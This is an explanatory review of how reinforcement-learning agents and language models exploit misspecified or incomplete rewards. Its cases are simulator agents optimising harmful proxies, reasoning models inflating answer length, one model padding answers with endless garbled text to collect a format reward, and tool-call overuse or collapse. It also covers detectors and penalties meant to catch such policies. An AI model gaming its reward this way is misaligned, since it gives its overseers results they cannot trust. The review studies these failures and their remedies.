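Of the harmless cases, acceleration is the most instructive, because its penalty was too small in the same simulator where lane changes did cause harm. The agent may have had little use for more acceleration. Constant speeding up and braking tends to hold up the cars behind, so a policy that shortens commutes may drive smoothly whatever the penalty. Fertilizer use can follow the same pattern. If each kilogram of nitrogen added 50 kg of maize up to a dose of 200 kg and damaged the crop beyond that, the best dose would be 200 kg at any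 nitrogen price from 0 to just under 50 kg of maize per kilogram. The agent has more reason to overuse lane changes, since a car can gain by moving into a faster lane while the cars around it slow down.

The penalties for illness and for movement in Riverraid were also too low, but they were not zero. They may still have been enough to prevent overuse that comes from indifference, just as one cent per kilogram is enough in the invented maize field.

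The shooting penalty is the opposite mistake, because it penalizes an input that should carry no penalty. An agent that gave the penalty too much weight would shoot too little. But players score in Riverraid by shooting things, so the points for a hit presumably outweighed the penalty and the agent kept shooting.

With language models in mind, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which reward errors matter for a simplified learner that makes a single choice. They show that two kinds of error usually have little effect. One is a wrong score for an option that still scores below the learner's average at the start, unless that option is really the best one. The other is a wrong score for an option that the learner almost never picks at first. If the traffic agent rarely tried hard acceleration, too small a penalty for it would hardly have affected training.

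However, the second result holds only for a limited period of training, and the option's permitted starting frequency shrinks exponentially as that period lengthens. A proxy that is harmless in a short run may therefore become harmful with more training. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found suggest a similar risk with more capable agents. Four of their proxies were harmless for the agents they trained, but a larger network might still have found a way to exploit them. Training an agent on the correct weights as well, and comparing how much acceleration each agent uses, would show whether the penalty on acceleration made any difference.

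### High correlation and uneven detectors

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were often well correlated, even where optimising the proxy did harm. Checking whether the two rise and fall together can therefore miss a bad proxy.

The invented maize field shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of farmers spread 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare, a third 150 kg and a third 200 kg. Income from maize, which is the proxy when nitrogen is free, is $1,264, $1,461.50 and $1,580. Profit, the true reward, is $1,185, $1,343 and $1,422. The correlation between income and profit is 0.999. Yet if yields go flat above 250 kg, a dose of 1,000 kg brings in more income than any of these doses but a profit of only $829.50. The high correlation holds for the doses farmers already use and may not hold for others.

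Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Their detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions and flag a policy that differs too much. The detectors worked well on some tasks but little better than guessing on others, and none was reliable on all of them.

This type of detection is difficult because a policy that improves on the trusted one also acts differently from it. For an unpriced input, a simpler check is to add up how much each policy uses. The difference between 19,920 kg of nitrogen and 200 kg is obvious without a statistical test, but only if the designer thinks to check nitrogen use.

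### A penalty for straying

*Correlated Proxies* makes the comparison with a trusted policy part of training. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward, with correlation r, over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. This excludes rewards that were never a reasonable substitute for the true reward, but allows the two to differ by any amount in situations and actions that never arise under the base policy. The definition fits the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, where the two rewards are correlated under the base policy but the correlation breaks down once an agent optimises the proxy.

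A theorem then limits how badly a new policy can do:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy strays from the base policy. It is based on a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits a given combination of situation and action divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

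With the three groups of farmers as the base, a policy that always spreads 200 kg picks that dose three times as often as the farmers do, so χ² is 2. The proxy gain is 1.11 standard deviations and the deduction is about 0.07. The theorem therefore guarantees at least $103 more profit per hectare than the farmers' average, and the actual gain is $105. No farmer spreads 225 kg, the most profitable dose, or 1,000 kg, so χ² is infinite for both doses and the theorem gives no guarantee.

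The remedy is to train the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². A second neural network estimates the ratios by learning to distinguish the two policies' visits.

The diabetes simulator shows why the penalty applies to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its choices in each one. *Correlated Proxies* swaps the proxy and true rewards that Pan and colleagues used there, so that the proxy counts money and the true reward is health. An agent can then give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, yet leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in dose would remain small. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that no penalty based only on action choices can guarantee an improvement in general. The detectors of Pan and colleagues compared actions, so they may have missed such cases too.

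The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The penalties in it use χ².

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
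| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic and diabetes, the full penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic it closed 11%, and the best of the other versions tested closed 21%. The pandemic figures are probably lower because the base policy imitates strategies that include those of real governments, along with their political costs. The penalty stops the agent from going far beyond those costs, but the proxy doesn't reward reducing them. On a farm, the same method would keep an agent's nitrogen use close to its neighbours' even if they use too much.

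These results are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who needs a proxy could not measure the true reward to find that strength.

### Unknown prices and missing ones

Liu and colleagues keep the idea of a trusted policy but train the agent for the worst case. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and maximise the agent's score on the least favourable one. This also gives a tighter guarantee:

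true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The guaranteed gain for the policy that always spreads 200 kg rises from $103 to $105, which is the exact answer in such a small example.

In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights, so a designer would need to list the quantities but not their weights. Both versions did better in the worst case than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, but their results on the true reward were only competitive. When Liu and colleagues tested the agents on rewards that included quantities missing from the training list, the second version did worse, while the general version was hardly affected. So knowing the list helps when a weight is wrong, but relying on it is a weakness when a quantity is missing. Someone must also choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge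 that there is no principled way to do so.

They also found that the earlier method undertrained the network that estimates the ratios, so agents still reached situations that the trusted policy never visits. More training reduced this a good deal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that staying close to a mediocre policy limits how good the agent can become, so they repair the reward instead. They train an agent on the proxy, then collect judgments of which run is better in pairs that each contain one run by the agent and one by a reference policy. From these judgments they learn a correction to add to the proxy, then train the agent again and repeat. The correction is trained to leave the proxy's scores unchanged for pairs it already ranks correctly. For the other pairs, training favors lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's.

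When a reward function omits a cost, this method infers it from comparisons between runs. Someone who sees a strict lockdown with hardly any infections and prefers the other run gives information about political cost without having to name or quantify it. Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in every simulator, and the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. However, the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, with some random error, and not from people. A person would have to notice the harm in a long record of a simulated patient or city.

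Even with the repaired reward, longer training eventually lowered the true reward in the diabetes simulator, though it did no damage in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

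## Language models trained with no charge for length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token takes computing time, memory and electricity. The most common way of training such a model uses an outcome-only reward, which doesn't account for these resources. The model attempts a problem with a known solution, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer gets the same reward whether it took 500 tokens or 50,000.

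Each token is an action and each answer is an episode. The whole reward comes at the end, usually with no discount. A discount like the maize agent's would have penalized longer answers. With a discount factor of 0.9998 per token, a right answer that took 10,000 tokens would be worth about 0.14 instead of 1.

### Comparing answers within a group

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training prominent in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1, and many developers now use the same method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

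advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

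Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ERR+* that all right answers in a group earn the same reward whatever their length, so the model gets little signal to prefer the short ones.

Answers often get longer during training. Some of the added length makes answers more accurate, some may come from how the update weighs long answers against short ones, and some is there only because the reward doesn't penalize it. All three can occur in a single training run.

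### Longer working that gets more answers right

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model from a base model without human-written solutions. DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero without such solutions, and it scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Tang and colleagues had their model write 16 answers per question and cut off any answer that reached a length limit, which they raised in stages from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Over the first 2,800 training steps, both the reward and the length of the answers rose steadily, and by the end of this stage the model scored 89.1% on the same test.

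In a later stage, they trained the model to work at three settings with different length limits. The last column gives its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Setting | Average tokens per answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 82.8 |
| High | 20,817 | 85.6 |

Like the yield curve, the curve of right answers against tokens rises and then flattens. Moving from the low setting to medium takes about 30,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, and moving from medium to high takes about 460,000. Tang and colleagues think that training the three settings together held the high one back, so the real curve may flatten less sharply. An additional right answer might be worth buying 460,000 tokens for an important unsolved problem, but not for checking homework. An outcome-only reward favors the extra tokens in both cases, so part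 of the growth in length is rewarded overuse whenever a right answer is worth less than the tokens cost.

### How the update weighs long answers

GRPO gives one advantage to a whole answer, but training adjusts the probability of each token, so the training objective has to combine the tokens' contributions. In their first stage, Tang and colleagues summed them. A right answer of 10,000 tokens then affects the network about ten times as much as one of 1,000. They chose this because base models tend to write too briefly to reason well. In tests on a smaller model, summing made answers longer, while dividing each answer's total by its length kept answer length flat.

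Tang and colleagues conclude that summing gives long answers extra credit, but this overlooks wrong answers. A wrong answer that is ten times as long is also penalized ten times as much. If long answers are right no more often than short ones, the two effects should cancel on average, and summing should lengthen answers only where length helps. The experiment shows that the choice matters a good deal in practice, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why.

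Dividing by length introduces a bias of its own. Jiang and colleagues credit a 2025 method called Dr. GRPO with correcting a length bias in GRPO's normalisation. Such a bias can arise because the division spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1.73, each token gets −0.00173 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but only −0.00017 in an answer of 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short right answers more than long ones. A model trained this way could come to write shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

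Papers disagree about which version to call GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes the original GRPO as dividing by length, but the formula in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does not divide by it. Knowing that a developer used GRPO is therefore not enough to predict how length will change.

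### Growth that earns nothing

Tang and colleagues found that the model's answers kept getting longer even on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. When they doubled the limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the average answer became nearly twice as long, but the reward rose only marginally. They call this "length inertia".

One explanation for the long answers to easy questions is that the training update sums over tokens, so they aren't clean evidence of what happens when a reward ignores length. But summing can't lengthen those answers directly, because when all 16 answers to a question are right, their advantages are all zero and they contribute nothing to the update. The length more likely comes from training on harder questions, where long working does help. The same network writes every answer, so a habit it learns on hard questions carries over to easy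 ones unless something discourages it there. A penalty per token would do that, but the outcome-only reward has none.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the reward came closer to being unaffected by length. It included a point for correct format, and in one version the format marked where the working ended but not where the answer did. The model gave its answer and then kept producing endless garbled text. Length rose quickly while the reward stayed level. The team fixed this by giving credit only to answers that ended with a proper stop marker.

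Random drift could produce some of this lengthening even if nothing in training favors longer responses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so it writes another 100 tokens on average. If training is equally likely to double or halve that chance, the average becomes either 50 or 200 tokens. The mean of those two is 125, which is more than the original 100, and random nitrogen doses were lopsided in the same way.

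Tang and colleagues then shortened the answers without changing the reward. They sampled several answers per question, kept the shortest correct one, had the model identify and delete redundant text, and retrained the base model on the result. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and further training with division by length raised it to 92.5%. On AIME problems that this model and four competitors all solved, it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the others. Choosing the shortest correct answer effectively penalizes length when the training data is selected.

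### A price for long answers

Arora and Zanette put the price into the reward itself in 2025. As Nohara and colleagues give the formula, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns

reward = 1 − α × S((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same question. S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

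Suppose the right answers to a question average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A right answer of 3,000 tokens is one standard deviation below the mean, so S is 0.27 and the reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.95. For a right answer of 5,000 tokens, S is 0.73 and the reward is about 0.85. The length penalty can never exceed α, so even a very long right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

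The charge for an answer's length depends on the current average length, which falls as the model learns to be brief. An answer of 3,000 tokens may be below average at first, but it is above average once the average has fallen to 2,000. The model therefore keeps being pushed to shorten its answers, whatever their length, until shortening them further makes more of them wrong. By contrast, a farmer who pays a fixed price for nitrogen stops cutting back when another kilogram is worth its price.

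Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small length penalty has the same effect as a large one on questions the model always gets right. If two correct answers to such a question are 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long, their rewards are 0.946 and 0.854 at an α of 0.2, and 0.997 and 0.993 at an α of 0.01. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. On harder questions, where some answers are wrong, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers dominates, and a small penalty has little effect.

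Li and colleagues compared this penalty at both strengths with other ways of controlling length. Two of these penalised correct answers longer than a fixed limit. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, after 800 training steps.

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
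| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The limits lowered accuracy mainly on the harder test, AIME. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on AIME fell by six points, while on MATH-500 it used half as many tokens and lost no accuracy. A cap on nitrogen fertilizer does similar harm in a very good growing year.

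Arora and Zanette's penalty had the opposite effect. On AIME it cut token use by about a fifth to a quarter without reducing accuracy, but on MATH-500 it lowered accuracy by between 11 and 27 points. Making α twenty times larger changed the length on MATH-500 by only 6%, as we would expect from the arithmetic of easy questions.

Li and colleagues' own method multiplies the reward by 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length). They argue that multiplying is better than subtracting because a wrong answer then gets no reward, however short it is. But Arora and Zanette's penalty also gives wrong answers no reward, so this can't explain the gap between the two methods. Division by the standard deviation can't fully explain it either, because the new method involves the same division and kept its accuracy. Li and colleagues also tune the strength of their penalty to avoid discouraging good answers,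 and this may matter more than the formula's shape.

When they penalised length in wrong answers as well, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the shortest has the highest reward, so training teaches the model to give up sooner. Something similar happened to the maize agents that learned to buy no fertiliser at all.

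The timing of a length penalty also affects accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained models with a bonus for right answers in which the model's uncertainty about its next token repeatedly dropped, a pattern they had found more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Average accuracy was 62.6% when they applied the bonus and a length penalty from the start, and 68.4% when they trained with the bonus first and added the penalty later. They attribute the difference to the early penalty removing uncertain, exploratory passages before the model has learned to use them.

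### The length at which accuracy peaks

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several length penalties of varying strength and tested them on mathematics and programming. In most cases accuracy rose with length up to an intermediate value, then levelled off or fell. One model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% on the 2024 AIME with answers of over 12,000 tokens, while the best version trained with a penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600. The model trained without a penalty therefore did worse on accuracy, which its reward measured. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

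Longer reasoning can make a model's single answers less accurate while making its most common answer right for more questions. Nohara and colleagues looked at both measures. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. With short reasoning, it gets the first right nine times and the second twice, and five of its answers to the second share the same mistake. Its accuracy is 55%, and its most common answer is right only for the first question. With long reasoning, it gets the first right six times and the second four times, and its mistakes are all different. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its most common answer is right for both questions.

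The findings were roughly that, as answers lengthened, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers varied more around it. The best penalty for length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes a vote among many answers can benefit from reasoning that would be too long for someone who asks only once.

A length penalty can also reduce accuracy considerably while shortening answers only modestly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, compared a published model that another group had trained with a length penalty to the model it started from. On the 2025 AIME, the original scored 60.00% with 6,595 tokens per answer, and the penalised model scored 51.25% with 5,599, a drop of almost nine points in accuracy and 15% in tokens. The penalised model had been through additional training, so the penalty may not be responsible for the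 whole loss.

Zhang and colleagues shortened the original model's answers by a similar amount without retraining it. They trained a second network to predict how many tokens remain at any point in an answer, then used its predictions to bias the choice of each next token towards shorter continuations. The original model then scored 54.17% with 5,611 tokens. On a test of 30 problems, its three-point lead over the penalised version could easily be due to chance.

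The same technique did far better than a hard limit imposed after training. On simple word problems, a small model with the tilt got 63% right, averaging about 200 tokens per answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead cut off answers to reach the same average length, it got 6% right. The model could evidently solve many of these problems briefly, but nothing had led it to do so.

### Answers that shrank to almost nothing

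Agents do not always overuse an input that the reward function leaves out. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. With plain GRPO, 90% of the reward was for choosing the right option and 10% was for the format, which required some working before the answer. The reward did not depend on length. After a brief plateau, responses shrank steadily until almost nothing was left of them by the end of the 400 training steps. Accuracy still improved on all three tests, from 65.2% to 75.2% on one of them.

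Yu and colleagues describe this as a shortcut to terse answers, but it may have been a sensible one. Detecting birdsong in a recording depends mainly on hearing it, and they note that needless reasoning on questions of perception makes a model more likely to invent things. If longer answers are wrong slightly more often, GRPO will shorten them even though the reward doesn't penalise length, just as an agent with free fertiliser would use less if extra nitrogen damaged the crop.

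The researchers then changed the reward but kept the same model and questions. Another AI system scored the model's reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it cited the right sounds as evidence. Answers grew without bound because longer reasoning could satisfy more criteria.

Whether answers get longer or shorter during training therefore depends on whether a few more tokens, at the model's current length, make a higher reward more or less likely. In competition mathematics, extra tokens help for thousands of tokens, but in these audio questions they seem to have hurt almost from the start. When a chatbot is trained on a learned imitation of human ratings, the ratings model may simply score long answers higher, as Li and colleagues note, whether or not the length helps anyone. If extra tokens don't affect the reward, length depends on side effects of training, such as habits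 the model picked up on other questions or the way the update sums over tokens.

Yu and colleagues stopped the growth by adding 0.15 × (1 − length ÷ 256) to the reward, so each token lowers it by about 0.0006. The criteria can earn up to 0.5 in total, and with five in use at a time, satisfying one more earns about 0.1 on average. This raises the overall reward only if it takes no more than about 170 extra tokens. Choosing the right option earns 0.9, which exceeds the length penalty for even the longest permitted answer, 1,024 tokens, so the model never gains by giving up a right answer to save words.

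This penalty also applied to wrong answers, but it did not cause the collapse that Li and colleagues saw, presumably because the criteria rewarded the model for showing its working. Length stayed stable throughout training. With the penalty, accuracy on the three tests was 78.0%, 65.8% and 65.9%, compared with 77.2%, 64.6% and 65.2% without it. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.15 to 0.20 eliminated the gain. Differences of about a point could be due to chance on tests of this size, two of which have 1,000 questions each.

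## Language-model agents trained with no charge for tool calls

A language model can work as an agent by making tool calls, which are requests to other software. The model writes a web search or a short program, an outside system runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before continuing. Calls take time and computing power, and some services bill for each one, but an outcome-only reward doesn't account for any of this, just as it doesn't account for length.

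A call also adds computation to every later step, because its result stays in the text and the model processes the whole text again at each step. If each call returns 1,600 tokens, then in a task with eight calls the model processes the first result eight times, the second seven times and the last once, for a total of 57,600 tokens. With four calls the total is 16,000. Halving the number of calls therefore removes almost three quarters of this processing, although servers that keep earlier computations in memory can reduce the work of rereading.

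### Calls on questions a model could answer alone

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use tools they don't need. Sixteen models answered GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, eight times without tools. If a model got a problem right in at least half of its attempts, the problem counted as simple for that model, and otherwise as complex. The models then tried the problems again with an optional Python interpreter.

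| Models | Calls, simple problems | Accuracy, simple (%), without → with tool | Calls, complex problems | Accuracy, complex (%), without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 0.53 | 93.2 → 86.4 | 0.58 | 16.4 → 46.0 |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2 → 89.9 | 1.57 | 18.3 → 29.1 |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 95.8 → 81.3 | 0.93 | 14.1 → 15.6 |

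On simple problems, the models averaged 0.93 interpreter calls per problem, nearly all of them unnecessary, and their accuracy fell. They called the interpreter almost as often on these problems as on complex ones, where it helped more. In a separate test, none of the available tools was relevant to the question, yet the leading models called a tool in about 20% of cases and the open models did so in 37.5%.

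Some of the fall in accuracy is probably an artefact of how the problems were sorted. The scores without tools seem to come from the same eight attempts that decided which problems were simple. A lucky run could therefore put a problem in that group, and fresh attempts at it would tend to score lower with or without a tool. That might account for a point or two, but not for the 49 points that Llama-3.2-3B lost. The baseline for Claude Haiku 4.5 also looks odd, because only 360 problems counted as simple for it, compared with 1,092 for the much weaker Llama model. Some of its answers may have been marked wrong because of formatting rather than arithmetic.

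An outcome-only reward already penalises wrong answers, so the lack of a separate penalty for tool calls can't explain calls that make answers worse. Training on outcomes should remove those calls and leave the harmless ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports roughly this for a model that can crop and enlarge images. Outcome-only training reduced the harm from the model's tool calls and kept much of their benefit.

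### More training, more calls

Zeng and colleagues express the choice as a formula. A call is worth making if

gain in the chance of a right answer × reward for a right answer > price × cost of the call

If the reward has no penalty for tool calls, a call raises the expected reward whenever it improves the agent's chance of success, even by a hundredth of a percentage point, so training encourages overuse. A call that doesn't change the chance of success has no effect on the expected reward.

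Qwen2.5 models of three sizes trained on competition mathematics with an outcome-only reward and a limit of 16 tool calls per problem. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The trained models exceeded a ceiling that Zeng and colleagues had estimated from the largest number of calls in right answers before this training. That ceiling may be too low for problems the models only later learned to solve. Some of the extra calls were surely useful, since the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 10.4% before it learned to use tools and 40.0% afterwards.

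They then continued training with a charge for tool calls, so that a right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call, while a wrong one still earned −1. For a model with a 90% chance of being right without tools, one call now increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above 92.3%.

During this training, the 7B model's calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77 per problem, or by 59.4%. The paper's abstract gives 66.7%, which comes from a different measurement, the average over three tests of the finished models:

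| Test | Calls without charge | Calls with charge | Accuracy without charge (%) | Accuracy with charge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0 | 35.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Average | 5.1 | 1.7 | 51.9 | 50.8 |

Charging for tool calls eliminated most calls on the easy problems without lowering accuracy. The four-point drop on the 2024 AIME may be due to chance, since that test has only 30 problems.

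Another set of runs in the paper varied how many attempts the model made at each problem and how random the attempts were. These runs reduced tool calls much less, from 5.11 to 4.72 at best. Zeng and colleagues present them as tests of the same reward and don't explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is safer to trust than its size.

### Models that misjudge what they know

Zeng and colleagues also attribute tool overuse to models misjudging their own knowledge, a cause unrelated to whether the reward penalizes calls. They had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate how reliably each model could solve it alone. A model that judged its own knowledge well would call tools less often on the problems it knows best, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the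 time, and often made none on problems that it nearly always got wrong.

To correct this, they collected pairs of correct answers to the same problem, one using at most one call and the other using many, and trained models to prefer the one with fewer calls. ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools, made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by three points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained one point. This training in effect penalizes calls, so the result shows that many calls were unnecessary but doesn't show that the models learned where their knowledge ends.

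*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes the opposite view, that models can tell when they need a tool but fail to act on it. Prompting them to make fewer calls removed useful calls along with useless ones, and accuracy fell more per call avoided on hard tasks than on easy ones. Having the model reason before each decision helped only partly. For Qwen3-14B, it reduced the accuracy loss per call avoided from 14.9 to 6.6 on easy tasks, but the loss on hard tasks was still 34.7. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described the calls in words and almost never issued a valid one.

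The two causes probably reinforce each other. If a needless call doesn't harm the answer, an outcome-only reward does not train a model to recognize that the call was unnecessary.

### A budget for each task

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined tool calls one at a time. They collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of research questions that need web searches, files and calculations. Another language model judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. On one question, one model found the trial it needed with its first search and fetched the page with its second call, then made 13 more calls, many of them repeats of the same search. The judge worked from finished attempts, so the 68% may include searches that looked sensible at the time.

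Their reward multiplies two numbers:

reward = delivered value × efficiency factor

The delivered value is 1 for a right answer. A wrong answer earns partial credit for evidence, at most 0.3.

The efficiency factor depends on a budget that Ye and colleagues fix before training. A language model cuts a successful example solution down to its essential steps. The number of steps is the budget B, and the facts that the steps have to find form a checklist. The cost of an attempt is then

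u = calls ÷ B + share of the checklist not found

An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two. Finally,

efficiency factor = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is less than the lowest reward for a right answer. The number γ sets how steeply the factor falls and is normally 1.

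A correct answer that finds all the evidence in exactly B calls, the full budget, has a reward of 1 and a u of 1, where u is here the number of calls divided by B. On a short task with a budget of 3, a fourth call raises u to 1.33 and lowers the reward by about 0.16, to 0.84. On a longer task with a budget of 10, an eleventh call raises u only to 1.1 and lowers the reward by about 0.05, to 0.95. The slope of the curve at u = 1, which is 0.5 ÷ B per call, gives similar drops of 0.17 and 0.05. Far beyond the budget, another call barely lowers the reward. With a budget of 3, the thirteenth call lowers it by about 0.001.

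The penalty for missing evidence stops a model from skipping the search to save calls. An attempt with no calls finds nothing on the checklist, so its u is also 1, and it earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. However, with a budget of 3, a model that already knows the answer earns 1 by giving it at once and 1.16 by first making two calls that confirm everything. Zeng and colleagues would call that tool overuse. Rewarding those calls is defensible for research questions, where an answer without evidence may be a guess, but the same reward would suit arithmetic badly.

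Users can also choose the penalty for tool calls when they run the model. During training, a tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, and γ is 1.5 with the low tag and 0.67 with the high one. Near the budget, the penalty for a call is therefore 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high.

### Results by model size

Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 300 tasks and tested them on 165 GAIA questions, with a limit of 20 calls. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls. The OTC column gives results for a competing method that penalizes calls by comparison with the model's own best attempts.

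| Size | Before training | OTC | Ye and colleagues, low effort | Ye and colleagues, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

After training, the 9B model at low effort made 59% fewer calls and processed 67% less text, as we would expect if each call adds to the text processed in later calls. Telling the untrained 9B model its budget in the prompt slightly increased the number of calls it made and lowered its success rate by almost five points.

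More than half of the 9B model's reduction in tool calls at low effort came from attempts that used to reach the 20-call limit. Nearly all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer. An outcome-only reward gives a failed attempt nothing whether it stops after five calls or twenty, so it doesn't discourage the extra calls. But according to the judge, 21% of the calls that training removed were necessary.

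That loss mattered more on easier questions. On four other tests, made up mostly of questions that need two facts, the 9B model did worse at both effort levels. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high. At low effort it made 23% as many calls on these tests as before training, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B. Neither of those models lost a significant amount of accuracy. Few of the calls on these questions are unnecessary, so the same pressure soon removes necessary ones.

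### Models that stop calling altogether

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced the OTC reward and reported up to 68.3% fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy. In the GRPO version, the target for each group of answers to a question is the fewest calls used in any correct answer. If correct answers used two, four and six calls, the target is two, and the answers that used four and six earn less.

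This target moves as the model changes. Once most attempts use two calls, one right answer with a single call lowers the target to one, and a lucky guess lowers it to zero. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with this reward, its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. In a longer run it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training fell too. (The OTC result in the table for this size comes from before the collapse.)

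An agent that has stopped making tool calls may not resume them even when its answers are wrong, because if no attempt in a group includes a call, the group contains no evidence that a call would have helped. The maize agents that learned to apply nothing were stuck in much the same way.

Ye and colleagues guard against this by adding the example solution, with its 7 to 12 calls, to each group of eight attempts. If all eight fail without calling a tool, the example raises the group's average, so training discourages those attempts. If the model's attempts do better than the example, training doesn't push the model toward the example. Their 27B model settled at about three calls per attempt in the longer run.

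It is unclear why only the 27B model collapsed under OTC. A larger model may guess right more often without tools, which would bring the target to zero sooner. But Ye and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for this model. They used their own version of OTC, and *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports that the original code is not public.

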